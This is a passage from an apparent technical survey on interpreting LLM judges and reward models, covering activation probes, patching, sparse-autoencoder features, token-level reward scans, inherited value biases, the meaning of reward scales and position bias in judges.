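Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted that a probe would not help when a judge grades one answer against a rubric, because the judge has no second answer to prefer for its length. They tested this on 80 ratings from each of two sets of human ratings in Indian languages. The probe's average rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.017 on one set and −0.053 on the other. The correlations for the judges' reported scores were also near zero, at −0.006 and 0.013.

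The prediction held, but nothing in the comparison tracked the human ratings. The judges may have lacked the information, or 80 ratings may have been too few to train a probe. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) did find some agreement between 42 judges and people on subjective rubrics in two Indian-language benchmarks, but it was only 58 to 66% as strong as the agreement among people. The judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, which suggests that they shared a standard different from the human one. If a judge's activations represent only that shared standard, a better way of reading them won't recover the human one.

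A lack of surface cues can't be the whole explanation, because LAGER and the summary probes improved scores for single texts. Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile the results by arguing that reading the activations helps whenever the output stage introduces the error. Such errors can come from surface cues or from poorly calibrated rating probabilities. This account fits Girrbach and colleagues' results for Qwen3, but the surface-confound score can't detect errors caused by poor calibration.

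### How early a verdict forms

If the output stage introduces errors, the information behind a verdict should exist before the verdict is readable. Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 41 judges on pairs of answers in one order, then in the reverse order. They patched the final token's activations from the second run into the first at each of ten depths. The verdict changes when the patched activations already contain enough of the decision. For each judge, they recorded the earliest depth at which patching changed the verdict for more than half of 8 to 12 pairs. They also used the logit lens to find where the final verdict first became readable.

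Patching worked at a median depth of 0.58 of the network and the lens at 0.91, or about layers 19 and 29 in a 32-layer model. Patching worked earlier than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements. Middle layers thus contain enough information to change the verdict, in a form that later layers can use but the output layer can't yet decode.

The decision may not be settled 0.58 of the way through the network, because a patch copies the whole vector, including information that later layers may still have to compare. The test also used few pairs and only ten depths. For single answers graded by rubric, the decision formed later, at 0.9 to 1.0 of the network. Judges whose verdicts could be changed early did not gain more from a probe (rank correlation 0.06), so an early decision doesn't explain why some judges' activations are more informative than their verdicts.

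### Whose standard does the probe learn?

The main objection to these comparisons is that the probe has information the judge never received. Gemma got a definition of fluency and a short rubric, while the probe was trained on 1,280 expert ratings, from which it could learn how lenient the experts were and what they ignored. The probe may agree better with the experts only because it learned their standard, using details of the text that any capable language model represents.

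Shuffling the labels can't show whether a probe has learned only the labellers' standard, because shuffling removes that standard from the labels and such a probe would fail the test too. Controls for surface features rule out the simplest case, where the standard is "shorter is better".

Giving two methods the same number of labels makes the comparison fair only if both can learn from them. Mukherjee and Sitaram gave several methods the same 256 labels. The probe averaged 68.2%, compared with 61.7% for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position, but the prompt was fixed and couldn't use the labels. In a separate test, they used 256 labels to fine-tune the judges with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The original verdicts scored 55.0%, the probes 63.4% and the fine-tuned judges 72.4%. A judge can evidently learn a great deal from labels about what a benchmark's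 raters want. The refitted output of Haldar and colleagues is a fairer comparison, because it learns from the same ratings as the probe and differs only in its inputs. The probe still beats it by about 0.17 on coherence and 0.18 on fluency.

Mukherjee and Sitaram's transfer tests support the objection. A probe trained on LLMBar did 29 percentage points worse than the verdict on RewardBench 2. Probes trained on seven benchmarks and tested on the eighth beat the verdict in only one of eight cases. If these probes were reading a general assessment of quality, they should have transferred better.

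The unsupervised read-outs provide the best evidence, since they aren't fitted to the labellers' standard. LAGER with equal weights improved four of the six judges, and the principal-component probe beat the stated choice almost everywhere. Maiya and colleagues also fitted probes on the ordinary parts of LLMBar and tested them on the adversarial parts, so the probes had no adversarial labels from which to learn that shorter answers win. For Llama 3.1 70B, both kinds of probe became less accurate on the adversarial parts, but they lost less accuracy than the prompted judge on all except one.

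In an intermediate case, Girrbach and colleagues trained some probes to tell responses by stronger models from responses by weaker ones, without using any ratings. On pairwise comparisons, these probes were on average within about one percentage point of probes trained on GPT-4's preferences. They were clearly worse at ranking 22 responses to the same prompt for two of the three judges. Probes seem able to detect rough differences in quality without a labeller's standard, but may need one for finer distinctions.

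Even with these controls, the results show only that a probe can decode the information. The probe may combine details of the text into an assessment that the judge never made. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same texts with a prompt that doesn't ask for a judgement, such as a request to translate them, and training a probe on those activations. If this probe predicted human ratings equally well, its information would come from the model reading the text rather than judging it. The probe could still grade better than the judge, but that would not show that the judge had computed a more accurate assessment than the one it reported.

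## What in a response moves a reward model's score?

A reward model's score is easier to break down than a judge's because its linear head makes the reward a sum of terms, one for each component of the model. But developers want to know whether a response scored well for its facts or for its polite tone, and the terms only give the contributions of attention heads and MLPs.

A component's contribution is also a poor guide to its influence. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared contribution and influence in Skywork and ArmoRM, two reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. For one pair of responses, Skywork's last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points). Patching their activations from the rejected response into the run on the preferred one had almost no effect on the reward, but patching the first two MLPs moved it by 30.3 and 11.5 points. Over three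 pairs, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

Nadaf explains that other pathways can make up for a late MLP, whereas every later layer depends on the early ones. The patches may also have scrambled the text. A change of 30.3 points is nearly five times the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in that category, so the patch did more than swap one response's quality for the other's. Three pairs per model is a small sample, but a component can clearly contribute a lot to a score without being what decided it.

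### From components to features

A sparse autoencoder offers terms that are closer to content. Each of its features has an activation fᵢ and a fixed direction dᵢ, and substituting their sum for h in r = w·h + b gives

r ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + constant

A feature's weight, w·dᵢ, is the same for every response, and only its activation changes. A feature with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 4 adds 2 points, and one with a weight of −0.3 and an activation of 5 subtracts 1.5.

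The formula is approximate because the part of h that the autoencoder misses can also affect the reward. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied autoencoders trained on an ordinary Llama model to reward models built from it. The reconstructions were good in the first ten layers and much worse after that, probably because reward training changes the later layers most. *IR³* (2026) trains its autoencoder with an extra penalty for errors along w, so that the remaining errors affect the score less.

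Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the approximation by making the features part of the reward model, which they call SARM. They built the larger version in four steps:

1. They kept the first half of the layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at that depth, using about 50 million text sequences. They used only the last token of each sentence, to get features of whole passages rather than single words.
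3. They froze the autoencoder's encoder and put a linear head directly on its features, so that r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …, where zᵢ is the activation of feature i.
4. They trained the head and the remaining Llama layers on about 80,000 comparisons, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

This gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. GPT-4o named the features from texts that activated them. A feature it linked to harmful actions and advice has a negative weight, and one it linked to calculations and programming has a positive weight.

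Zhang and colleagues then multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety by a constant. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores hardly changed. Changing the weight must change the score of any response that activates the feature, so the useful finding is that the feature was active mainly on the intended responses. However, the other scores come from a large, mixed set of responses, so a change in a small group of them would be hard to see.

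The design did not visibly reduce accuracy. SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, against 71.8% for a Skywork model that uses a full 8-billion-parameter Llama. It did worse on the safety questions (91.3% against 94.2%). Accuracy fell to 68.4% when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained encoder, so the features helped. But the Skywork figure comes from a public leaderboard, and the cleanest comparison would be with an ordinary head on the same half-depth model.

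The depth of the layer that supplies the features matters more. In a version built on a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 36% with features from layer 7, 63% from layer 14 and 64% from layer 21.

### Features in an unchanged reward model

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and use an autoencoder only to inspect it. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this with two small Llama reward models that they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly concerning safety. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations from three-quarters of the way through the network. For each feature, they added up its activations over all preferred responses (H⁺) and all rejected ones (H⁻), then computed

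s = (H⁺ − H⁻) / (H⁺ + H⁻ + C)

C is the average of H⁺ + H⁻ over all features, and it stops rarely active features from getting extreme values of s. If a feature totals 300 on preferred responses and 100 on rejected ones, and C is 100, then s is 0.4. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative values of s, and 32 got the top rating.

This score measures how a feature relates to the preference labels, not how it affects the reward. To test that, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of one feature by five, choosing a feature that GPT-4o had linked to refusals and to text that discourages violence. The reward for preferred responses rose by 1.04 points on 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. The feature can therefore raise the reward, although Shi and colleagues did not compare it with a random feature. The small change on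 chat pairs mainly shows that the feature is rarely active there, because multiplying an activation of zero has no effect.

Shi and colleagues also used the features to clean the training data. With the 32 features, they identified the 4% of comparisons whose preferred response looked least safe relative to the rejected one, removed them, and retrained the models. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% for the larger one. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0% and 94.3%, respectively.

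Sun and colleagues tested an intervention on features more widely, in six reward models. They wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown formatting and one without, and switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Average accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on pairs where the wrong response had the better formatting, but fell by 5.1 points where the right response had it and by 1.0 where the formatting was equal. Overall accuracy rose by only about half a point, because the main effect was to remove a cue that had helped on some pairs and hurt on others.

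### When the label is wrong

These breakdowns are informative only if the features are named accurately, and some of the published names look wrong. The top-ranked feature in SAFER is described as responding to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but its s is +0.59, so it is more active on the preferred responses. It may respond to refusals that mention the harm. In *SteerRM*, an automatic description linked one feature to sections that highlight key attributes of items, but the example texts show that it responds to the asterisks that mark bold text.

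Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of how relevant each feature is to safety with human ratings. The two matched exactly for over 80% of 500 features and never differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. But GPT-4o and the human raters saw the same excerpts, so both would be misled if the excerpts had something in common other than what actually activates the feature.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, Manta and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in mathematical reasoning. The researchers took 1,000 solutions that had earned a high reward in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They ran the texts through Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model rather than a reward model, and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. Some of the autoencoder's features cleanly separated the two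 groups, which might suggest that these features represent good reasoning.

A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones. The high-reward solutions were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A simple classifier that used only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section was closed had a 70% chance of ranking a random high-reward text above a random low-reward one (an AUC of 0.70). A classifier based on short word sequences reached an AUC of 0.84 without using any activations.

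Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. Completeness is probably only part of the explanation, since the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed the words and symbols that mark a final answer. The groups must also have differed in other wording, perhaps because they contained different kinds of problem. Completeness is a legitimate reason for a higher reward, because an unfinished solution can't give the right answer. But it would be a mistake to call such a feature "good reasoning" and expect it to detect a faulty argument in a complete solution.

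SARM's "calculations and programming" feature may have the same problem. Two of its three example texts end with a boxed answer, and the third is a closing remark about code. The feature might respond to the end of a finished technical answer, whether or not the calculation is right. Replacing the final number with a wrong one, or removing the last line, would help show whether the feature responds to the calculation or to the ending.

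### Scoring every one-token reply

Another approach is to look only at which responses score highest and lowest, without naming any features. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten leading open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as a reply. That is about 128,000 replies for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2.

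Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different scores. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for sexual violence and murder. The one based on Llama scored "freedom" highest. Most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code, but the second-lowest went to "homosexuals". Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups often appear in rejected, harmful responses in the training data, so the models learn to penalise the names themselves.

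To compare the models with people, the researchers used a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. Each reward model scored more than 7,000 of the site's items as answers to a similar question. The average Kendall's tau was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors. Ignoring ties, this means that two models put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a model and the visitors about 65%. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Some disagreement with the visitors is expected, since they weren't a representative sample, saw pictures, and answered a different question. The disagreement between models is harder to explain this way, since they all answered the same question.

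Changing "greatest" to "worst" did not simply reverse the ranking, because many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few replies, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The reward therefore seems to depend on both how well a word fits the question and whether it is an acceptable reply at all. The wording also affected how finely the models distinguished between words. With "greatest", eight of the ten models had scores that rose more steeply with positivity among positive words than among negative ones. With "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but only five models showed this.

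These results may not apply to ordinary responses. Reward models train mostly on full replies, and their training data would include few comparisons that show whether a fragment of code is worse than an isolated noun. Much of the bottom of the ranking may therefore be extrapolation. A single word also lacks the context that would show whether a mention of a group is respectful or hostile.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues used a token-swapping algorithm to search for longer replies that one Gemma-based reward model scored especially high or low. Some patterns persisted, including low scores for code fragments and for the word "Jews". But many of the highest-scoring replies were ungrammatical strings with emojis or bold markers, so a search for extreme scores can find responses a chatbot would hardly ever write.

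### Preferences inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" depended on which language model the reward model was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored words from a psychological word list on ten leading reward models, using 54 versions of the question. The list covers agency (individual goals, as in "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family"). When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed.

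On average, communion words outnumbered agency words among the ten highest-scoring tokens in both groups of models, but by a smaller margin in the Llama-based ones. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The same difference was present before any reward training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to these words, both in the assistant versions and in the raw pretrained ones. They also treated the gap between two assistant models as a reward. If reinforcement learning had turned Gemma into Llama, the reward behind it would be proportional to log(q/p), apart from a prompt offset, where p is Gemma's probability for a reply and q is Llama's. Very unlikely tokens can distort this ratio, so the researchers weighted it:

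score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

"Freedom" had the highest score (0.50) of more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest (−0.39), above only a formatting marker. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

Published reward models also differ in their training data and methods, so the researchers trained their own from both base models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The source of the data made little difference.

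That number may not hold for other base models or training methods. Reward models based on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and they still differed from both other families after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two published models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its preferences. In the researchers' own runs, training changed only a small set of added weights (LoRA), so training all the weights might remove the gap with less data.

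These runs are good evidence that the base model affects the reward, because they used the same data and settings. They don't show how often the base model changes the ranking of two full responses, which usually also differ in accuracy, relevance and tone. The inherited preference would probably matter most when two responses are otherwise about equally good, such as two pieces of career advice that differ mainly in whether they put ambition or family first.

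## What do the zero point and the gaps of a reward scale mean?

A reward model trained on comparisons learns which of two responses should score higher, but developers often use its scores for more than ranking. They may filter a training set by keeping every response with a reward above 5, although this training doesn't guarantee that a 5 stands for the same quality on every prompt. They may also read a gap of 3 points as a strong preference, but equal gaps don't necessarily stand for equal improvements.

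### The free zero point

Take any function c(x) of the prompt x and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on these margins, so it is the same for r′ as for r. The prompt offset c(x) could be +10 for cooking questions and −10 for legal ones without changing how well the reward model fits the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also concludes that the loss concerns whether one response should outscore another rather than whether either is good.

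The offset is harmless for many purposes. It can't change which response to a prompt scores highest. It also can't change which of two chatbots has the higher average reward on the same prompts, because it adds the same amount to both averages.

The zero point matters when responses to different prompts are compared. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 1 and 2, and two answers to a legal question score 5 and 6. Keeping the top half of the four means keeping both legal answers. Subtracting 4 from both legal scores doesn't change the ranking within either prompt, but the top half then contains the better answer to each question.

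### Selecting responses across prompts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether the level of a prompt's scores helps or hurts this kind of selection. Six open reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 1,512 responses to 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of responses with the highest rewards had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

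The researchers then had two small language models write twelve reference responses to each prompt, and subtracted the references' average reward from each candidate's reward. This didn't change the rankings within any prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the selected set by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the worst case, a Skywork model, the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65. As a result, the model lost about three-quarters of its advantage over random selection.

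In the same test, the LLM judges Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost 0.10 and 0.22 points, respectively. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response follows its instructions, the share of selected responses that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for the six reward models.

The loss leaves the overall reward level for each prompt free, but that level can still be useful because the head applies the same weights w to every prompt. If those weights pick out a direction in h that separates good answers from bad ones, answers to an easy question will tend to lie further along it, because most of them are good. One of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's checks fits this explanation. Across prompts, the average reward correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between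 −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful information depends on the response and its prompt together.

Subtracting the references' average reward also removes more than the offset. That average depends on both the offset and the quality of the references, and small models presumably write better answers to easy questions than to hard ones. The experiment shows that the level of a prompt's scores contains information about quality, but it can't separate that information from an arbitrary shift.

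A reward's absolute value gives only rough information about a response's quality. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet differences between prompts made up 34 to 64% of the variation in the six reward models' scores. Fixed thresholds also transferred badly from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2. A threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35% in the other half, but 46 to 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase could reflect better responses, since different models wrote the HelpSteer2 responses.

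Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own models to see whether ratings could fix the level. For the responses to one prompt, the average squared error between rewards and ratings splits into two parts:

average squared error = variance of the errors within the prompt + (average reward − average rating)²

The first part concerns only the differences between responses, and the second sets the prompt's level. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 on both parts, on both parts with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and on the first part alone, with five runs of each.

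Training on the first part alone gave the highest accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The larger model scored 76.1%, against 75.3% when trained on both parts, and the smaller model scored 74.2%, against 73.4%. But the sets these models selected were rated 0.12 and 0.10 points lower. A developer who chose a reward model by pair accuracy, the measure most benchmarks use, would have chosen the worse one for filtering.

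Pair accuracy and selection don't always conflict. When the larger models used HelpSteer2 pairs instead, training on the correct averages improved both, and the selected set was rated 0.18 points higher than the set a Bradley-Terry model selected. It is unclear how much this matters for a finished chatbot, because a preliminary test found no difference between chatbots trained on the raw and the adjusted selections.

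### What a gap measures

The gaps have a clearer meaning than the zero point, at least in principle. If many raters compare the same two responses and a share p of them prefers A, the average loss at margin m is

−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(m))

This is smallest when σ(m) = p, which gives

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fitted margin is therefore the log-odds of choosing A. It is 0.41 if 60% of raters prefer A, ln 3 or about 1.10 if 75% do, and 2.94 if 95% do. The loss depends on the scale's unit but not on its zero point. Doubling every reward would keep all the rankings, but the model would predict that 90% of raters prefer A when only 75% do.

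A margin in these units measures agreement among raters, which can differ greatly from intensity, meaning how much better one response is. If two responses differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, 95% of raters might prefer the correct one. On another prompt, one response might warn about a dangerous drug interaction that the other leaves out, but if many raters don't notice, only 60% might prefer the safer response. The margin for the spelling mistake would then be about seven times as large. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a similar example in which nearly everyone notices both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the two corrections get equal margins.

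Agreement would measure intensity if raters perceived the true difference in quality plus random noise that was equally large for every pair, because a larger difference would outweigh the noise more often. The Bradley-Terry model makes this assumption, but both examples violate it, since some small differences are easy to see and some large ones are not.

Part of the assumption is testable. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a single reward can reproduce the log-odds of preferences exactly only if those log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of responses. For example, if 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, each reward gap is 1.10. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, so 90% should prefer A to C. If only 75% prefer A to C, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons exactly.

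A reward can pass this test without measuring quality. One that consistently favors concise answers or a familiar format passes perfectly, but it will reverse the ranking of any pair in which that preference outweighs the difference in quality that raters noticed.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always find the best chatbot from the winners of comparisons alone. Suppose two developers agree on every comparison, but one cares most about medical questions and the other about poetry. Their datasets are identical, so any method gives both of them the same chatbot. If the choice is between one that is better at medicine and one that is better at poetry, one developer gets the wrong chatbot. The proof assumes that each comparison has a fixed winner. If choices varied depending on how strong the preference was, repeating a comparison could reveal that strength, but preference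 datasets typically contain one comparison per pair.

### When each pair has one label

When a pair has only one label, the observed share is 100%, so the formula above gives an infinite margin. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, with no minimum. If a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights w doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. Margins then stop growing only because training ends or because regularisation penalises large weights. So a model with typical margins of 6 may have trained longer than one with typical margins of 3, rather than learned from clearer preferences.

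In practice, a reward model can learn how much raters agree from similar pairs. If raters are split three to one over many comparisons between a short answer and a detailed one, a model that can't memorise the pairs will settle near a margin of 1.10. A large model can memorise them, especially over several passes through the data. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found that a third pass made a Bradley-Terry model more accurate on RewardBench 2 but less accurate on new comparisons from its own dataset, which they attribute partly to overfitting.

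The meaning of a gap can also depend on the prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) used one reward model to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then compared each response's reward with its rank for that prompt. The relationship between reward and rank differed from prompt to prompt, so the same difference in reward could span many ranks on one prompt and few on another.

### Do the margins predict anything?

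If margins are log-odds, they should predict how often the higher-scoring response is the better one. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested this with the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Most questions in this benchmark have four responses, of which one is correct. The rewards imply that response i is the best with probability

Pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

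Thies and colleagues sorted these probabilities into ten bins and compared the average prediction in each bin with how often the response was correct. (Their appendix prints the formula without the exponentials. That version would depend on the prompt offset and could produce negative probabilities, so it is probably a slip in the notation.)

Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, whereas one small error can make a mathematical answer wrong.

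Good calibration alone doesn't make the margins informative. A model that gave all four responses the same reward would predict 25% for each and be perfectly calibrated, since one in four is correct. The benchmark records which response is correct rather than what share of raters would choose it, so a reward model that reproduced human disagreement exactly could look miscalibrated.

Another part of the benchmark compares gaps with each other, so the scale's unit doesn't matter. Some questions, like "name a prime number below 10", have several correct answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) gives credit when every correct answer outscores every wrong one, and when the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores the answer 7 far above the answer 5 can fail the second condition even though it ranks both above the wrong answer 8.

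A developer who needs probabilities can also rescale the margins afterwards. *WildReward* (2026) fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a·margin + b) matches how often the model is right. When these were fitted on half of a benchmark's pairs, predicted and actual accuracy on the other half differed by an average of 2.76 percentage points. This rescaling corrects the unit for pairs like those in the benchmark but adds no information about intensity.

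### Training with stronger labels

The alternative is to collect information about strength and use it in training. If raters say whether A is slightly or much better, the developer can require a larger margin m for the stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B − m)

With a margin of m = 1, a model that scores A one point above B gets the same loss as a tie in ordinary training. The method relies on raters using "slightly" and "much" in the same way and on the developer choosing sensible values of m. It doesn't fix the zero point, because the prompt offset still cancels. In tests on role-play dialogues, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) found that adding a margin raised a Bradley-Terry model's pair accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, and from 73.8% to 75.3% when the training data also included general conversations.

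*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra labels by computing m from the model's own probabilities. The margin is larger when the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred response than to the rejected one. This assumes that a model good at playing a character can also recognise good role-play, and it may reinforce the model's existing preferences. Length can also affect m, because the formula sums over tokens and longer responses are usually less probable. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over a Bradley-Terry model in ranking role-play responses, but their method also adds filtered and rewritten training examples, so the margin may not account for all of the improvement.

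Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of the strength signals. They sort comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, grouping them by rater where raters might differ, and train the model to give stronger preferences larger margins, without specifying how much larger. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

One paper tested three signals on a dataset with four ratings per comparison. Agreement among the raters raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. The raters' own statements that a preference was slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance, and response times did poorly. Agreement is what margins are supposed to measure, so the gain is good evidence that ordinary training on single labels recovers agreement imperfectly. It is little evidence about how strongly each rater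 preferred one response.

Whitfill and Slocum ask for intensity directly. Five raters stated how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. If w is that amount, the training loss is

(r_A − r_B − w)²

This assumes that an improvement worth $5 matters five times as much as one worth $1, and that hypothetical payments reflect what people value. The researchers divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, which stops generous raters from dominating but also removes any real difference in how much the raters care. Because w applies to a difference, the prompt offset is still undetermined, but this doesn't matter here because the researchers only need to choose between chatbots.

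In a small test, raters compared pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments favoured the raters' preferred chatbot 90% of the time, against 83% for training on winners. The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chatbot directly on each kind of label. On held-out pairs, the two versions favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each pair counted in proportion to its payment, the version trained on payments did better (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%), as one would expect if it gave minor improvements less weight.

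Regression on ratings of single responses fixes both the zero point and the gaps, since adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt would increase the error. But it assumes that going from 1 to 2 is as large an improvement as going from 3 to 4, and careful ratings are scarcer than comparisons. Zhang and colleagues train a comparison head and a rating head on a shared network so that the plentiful comparisons also improve the ratings. They report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter one. One version averages the two heads' scores. This works for ranking responses to one prompt, but the comparison head's scores can be offset by a different arbitrary constant for each prompt, which also affects comparisons of the averages across prompts.

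Like an LLM judge, an ordinal reward model gives a probability to each possible rating. The one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the ratings 1 to 9. It can still learn from comparisons, because two distributions give the probability that A outscores B:

P(A beats B) = Σₛ p_A(s) · [p_B(1) + … + p_B(s − 1)]

This calculation gave answer Y a 42% chance of outscoring answer X in the first section. Training raises the probability that the preferred response outscores the other. On the same 32-billion-parameter model, this training gave accuracy 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points higher than the Bradley-Terry loss did, depending on the benchmark.

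Comparisons alone don't make a scale from 1 to 9 absolute. A model that scores the answers to one prompt 1 and 2, and the answers to another 8 and 9, can satisfy both comparisons. The researchers therefore add labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", which shift the probability towards 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, respectively. With these labels, the calibration error on the first RewardBench fell from 10.6% to 5.2%, measured on the same three quality levels used in training. Pair accuracy on that benchmark fell from 91.3% to 88.9%, but it rose on two of the other three benchmarks.

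An ordinal scale doesn't automatically make rewards more comparable across prompts. WildReward uses ordinal regression on signs of user satisfaction to try to make its scores comparable across prompts. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's HelpSteer test, it selected a set with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models, including three trained only on comparisons.

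## How do answer order, length and other surface features change the score?

A gap between two scores should reflect a difference in quality, but it can also come from surface features, such as which response the judge read first or which one is longer. Researchers test for this by changing one feature while keeping the content the same, then checking whether the score changes. Order gives the clearest test, because swapping two responses can't change which one is better.

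### Swapping the order

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarise 200 Guardian science articles, each to about a tenth of its length. Four judges from 2024 and 2025 then chose the better summary in each of 1,200 pairs, once in each order. The researchers ran the test once with the article before the summaries and once with it after. The table shows how often a judge chose the same position in both orders, which means it preferred a different summary when the order changed.

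| Judge | Article first: chose 1st twice | Article first: chose 2nd twice | Summaries first: chose 1st twice | Summaries first: chose 2nd twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52% | 1% | 7% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11% | 17% | 10% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 12% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19% | 6% | 11% | 12% |

In total, between 24% and 53% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the layout. A high flip rate alone doesn't prove that a judge favours a position, because a judge that chose at random would flip half the time, with its flips split evenly between the two positions. Random noise can't explain DeepSeek's split of 52% against 1%, but it could explain GPT-OSS-120b's 11% against 12%.

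Which summary position the judges favoured depended more on where the article appeared in the prompt than on the judge. Three of the four judges leaned towards the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and towards the second when the article came after them. In seven of the eight results, the favoured summary was the one next to the article. A report that a judge "prefers the first answer" may therefore hold only for the prompt that was tested.

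Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why a single order isn't enough to measure this. They split a judge's log-odds of choosing A over B into a part for its preference, θ, and a part for position, β:

A shown first: log-odds = 2θ + 2β

A shown second: log-odds = 2θ − 2β

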